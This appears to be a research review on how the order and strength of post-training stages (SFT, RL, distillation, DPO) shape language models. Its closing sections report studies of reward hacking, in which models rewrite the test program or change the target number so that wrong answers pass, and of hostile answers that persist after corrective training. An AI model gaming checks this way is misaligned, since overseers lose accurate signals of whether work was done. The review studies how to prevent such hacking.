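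The average reward is 0.21, so with a learning rate of 1, A's score rises by 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079 and B's by 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.158. B gets 20 times as much reinforcement for the same reward, and the gap widens as B becomes more common. By the time the model earns the reward 99% of the time, it uses B 98.7% of the time and A only 0.27%, down from 1%, even though A always earned the reward. If an earlier stage had swapped the two starting rates, the model would have ended up using A most of the time instead.

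Real training also samples only a few answers per problem. Among groups of eight answers, 83% contain at least one that uses B, but only 8% contain one that uses A. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) contrasts a solution that a model finds once in five attempts with one it finds once in 100,000. Qu tested three small language models on tasks that combined several skills. Some of the models had mastered every skill separately but did not improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution. For these models, RL worked after a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions.

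The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer succeeds. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes how the model's own progress therefore changes which prompts it learns from, even when developers draw them at random from a fixed dataset. The model can forget prompts it had mastered, relearn them, and forget them again. Replaying earlier successful answers can reduce this forgetting.

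### Reinforcement learning and distillation in both orders

In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of post-training: SFT on a stronger model's solutions, RL with a reward for correct final answers, and on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model rates every token. The student had 4 billion weights and the teacher had 14 billion. Across six mathematics tests and one science test, the student averaged 18.9% at the start and the teacher averaged 42.1%.

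| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 29.2% |
| RL, then distillation | 28.4% |
| Distillation, then RL | 38.5–43.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 33.4–36.8% |

RL raised the student's score to 38.5%, and distillation then lowered it to 28.4%, about what distillation alone would have produced. When distillation came first, the final score was at least 10 points higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two orders come from separate experiments and the first stage generally used different problems from the second. The drop from 38.5% to 28.4% doesn't depend on the comparison, since it happened within a single training sequence.

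It may seem odd that a better teacher made the student worse. In distillation, the signal for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6, and training makes the token less likely even if it belongs to a correct solution. The student prepared with RL started further from the teacher than students prepared with SFT. It moved closer during distillation, but its accuracy fell, so it may have lost useful behaviors without gaining the teacher's ability. By contrast, a short period of SFT before distillation raised the best score from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented a later decline.

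The last two rows of the table show that models with similar accuracy can respond differently to the same next stage. When RL began, the students prepared with SFT were slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of the same RL, every student prepared with distillation was ahead of every student prepared with SFT. The distilled students were still improving, while the others had stalled by step 100, so a little more RL would probably not have closed the gap. However, the ranges cover different starting checkpoints, not repeated runs with new seeds.

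The length of the first stage also mattered. RL from the distillation checkpoint at step 50 reached 43.1%, while RL from later checkpoints, which had already lost accuracy, reached only 38.5% to 40.8%.

### High scores before RL can mislead

Developers often pick the SFT model with the highest test score and start RL from it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

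Some SFT choices raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RL. Eight passes over the same SFT examples gave a better SFT score than two passes, but a worse model after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores quickly, but those models gained less from RL than models trained on examples of varied length. For one Qwen3 model, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, yet RL applied directly to the base model gave a better final result than RL after SFT.

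Developers usually report the chance that a single answer is correct. Suppose one model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while another solves each problem half the time. The first scores 60% and the second 50%. But if each model gets 16 attempts per problem, the first still solves 60 problems and the second almost certainly solves all 100. RL can reinforce correct answers to every problem in the second model. The first model has no room to improve on the 60 problems it already solves, and it produces no correct answers to the other 40 for RL to reinforce. Kang and colleagues found that success over many attempts and loss on reasoning examples held out from SFT both predicted the result of RL much better than single-attempt accuracy did.

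A model's earlier rewards can also affect how fast it learns later. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on the same answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards. The rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers for one copy and fell on randomly chosen answers for the other. Schulz then cleared the optimizer state and trained both copies on a new task.

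The copy with consistent rewards learned faster in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, its probability of a correct answer rose by an average of 8.7 points more than the other copy's. In a related experiment, where each copy wrote its own answers, the faster learner sometimes started with the lower score. Both copies in that experiment reached about the same performance after 16 updates, so their history affected only how fast they learned. Schulz does not establish why consistent rewards helped. Random rewards push a model in no consistent direction, and any training with a consistent direction might have the same benefit. The models were also small and the tasks were artificial.

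### Training in sequence or all at once

Developers can avoid choosing an order for two datasets by mixing them. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, compared mixing with training in sequence, using a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Their datasets contained 421,000 brief solutions to mathematics problems and 152,000 solutions with long written reasoning. They trained one model on the brief solutions and then the long ones, another on both together, and a third on only the long ones. All three then went through the same RL. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, calculated from their results.

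| Data in SFT | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Brief solutions, then long ones | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Both mixed | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Long ones only | 48.9% | 59.0% |

The mixed model had by far the lowest score before RL and the highest afterwards. Its answers had often skipped the reasoning or used the wrong format, and RL soon corrected this. The other two models show even more clearly that scores before RL can mislead. They scored almost the same before RL, but the one trained first on the brief solutions gained only 3 points, while the one that never trained on them gained 10.

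Tang and colleagues think the sequential model forgot much of what it had learned from the brief solutions. Their evidence is that, after RL, it scored 59.2% on 100 problems from that dataset, while the mixed model scored 68.6%. But the mixed model led by even more on the six general tests, so this gap may only reflect its greater overall ability. The researchers also tried only one mixing ratio.

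Other researchers have combined imitation and RL in a single stage. Several reported better results than SFT followed by RL, but Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the advantage to software errors. Training programs often split a large batch into parts and add up the gradients, but in one widely used library, only the first part's gradient reached the optimizer. A second error gave some tokens too much weight. Fixing both raised the average score after SFT alone from 48.3 to 54.0.

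With the errors fixed, SFT followed by RL scored 57.0 on mathematics with a Qwen model, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. With a Llama model, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. The Llama model had seen less mathematics in pretraining, so it produced few correct answers for RL to reinforce. After SFT, it began RL with a training reward of about 60%, whereas the mixed methods began near zero. However, most of the scores for mixed methods are the published ones, and one mixed method beat SFT followed by RL on tests outside mathematics.

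These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, who mixed two datasets within SFT but still put RL last. In both studies, the best mathematics results came from finishing supervised training before starting RL.

### Raising and lowering β in DPO

The strength of a stage may have lasting effects as well as its order. Pollanen's DPO experiment is the most direct test of this. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

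−log σ(β × m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The shift m measures how much the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model:

m = log[p(preferred)/p_ref(preferred)] − log[p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)]

Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, along two paths that both ended at β = 0.01. Each score below is a right answer's log-probability per token minus a wrong answer's, averaged over a few questions and five seeds.

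| Test | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Scores were lower on the second path for all five seeds. Pollanen concludes that training at a high β can do damage that lasts after β comes down. The most serious problem with this conclusion is that the second path had 200 extra steps, which alone could explain the decline.

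The tests were also very small. In a separate run at β = 0.01, the three logic questions scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62. A change of about 1.2 on one question could therefore produce the whole difference in the logic average. Pollanen ran three comparisons, and none reached the p-value below 0.017 that a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require.

The design has two further problems. A strict test of hysteresis would raise β from 0.01 and then restore it, but the second path started at 0.02. Pollanen also does not report which reference model the second 200 steps used. If it was the model produced by the first 200 steps, DPO itself would have kept the second stage close to the result of the first.

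It is also unclear which path applied more pressure. Pollanen calls a higher β greater "alignment pressure", but DPO normally has the opposite interpretation. It comes from the goal of maximising

reward − β × divergence from the reference model

so a higher β holds the model closer to its starting point. If the preferred answer deserves 0.02 more reward, the ideal shift is m = 0.02/β, which is 2 at β = 0.01 but only 1 at β = 0.02. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pollanen suggests that a high β may constrain the updates, which agrees with the usual interpretation.

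However, a short run may not get near the ideal shift. Training starts at m = 0, where the gradient with respect to m has size β/2, so doubling β to 0.02 doubles the initial gradient. Pollanen's optimizer rescales gradients by their recent size, which would cancel much of this difference. The two paths may still have produced different models, but the experiment is only weak evidence that strong preference training causes lasting harm.

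### Reward hacking learned early

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. It is a natural place to look for path dependence in RL, because RL can reinforce a hack that the model already tries occasionally.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a test program checked the answer. The model could also edit the program, for example to make it accept any answer. Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat.

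The researchers then gave the other models SFT on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test program, including about 1.2% that had passed by cheating. After the same RL, two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. Another 8-billion-weight model never learned to cheat.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the RL on the 7-billion-weight model, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The reward and the other RL settings were identical, so fewer than 200 examples in an earlier stage determined which behaviour RL reinforced. The examples also influenced how models cheated. The model trained on them rewrote the test program, while one that had discovered cheating during RL changed the target number.

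Khalifa and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for detected cheating from the reward, which kept cheating below 20% on the puzzles. On a separate set of coding problems, cheating fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The original model's rate was 3%, so some of the tendency remained, although it could have come from SFT or from RL. Because the penalty applied from the start of RL, this experiment shows how well a better reward prevents a habit from growing, but not whether it removes one that RL has already made dominant.

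Evidence from supervised training suggests that later correction can leave traces of earlier training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The share of harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions fell to almost zero, but when the prompt asked for an answer as Python code, it was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model. A model trained on both kinds of data together, with 20% insecure code, gave such answers 22.3% of the time with the same prompt. Training on the harmless conversations last therefore worked much better than mixing them in, but a test without the coding prompt would have missed the remaining harmful answers.

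Reward hacking in RL can spread in a similar way. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. They also trained control models in a version with the loopholes closed. The model rewarded for cheating then misbehaved in other settings, unless the prompt during RL had said that cheating was allowed. Training it beforehand on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the spread.

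Dubiński and colleagues mention a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. One model still misbehaved in some contexts after later training on human feedback. That training used general human preferences rather than a corrected version of the reward that had taught the model to cheat.

None of these results comes from a clean test, in which a model learns a hack through RL and then continues training with the reward corrected. Such a test could use the environment from *Shallow Beliefs*. Some models would train with the loopholes open and then closed, and others with them closed throughout, for the same total number of steps. Several seeds and a long final phase would show whether any difference lasts. The formula for methods A and B suggests that it might, because even after cheating stops earning reward, the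 pressure against it is proportional to how often the model tries it. For the same average reward, the pressure against a hack used 0.1% of the time is a hundredth of that against one used 10% of the time. RL could therefore make a common hack rare fairly quickly but take far longer to remove it, and it would give no direct correction in situations that never come up in training.
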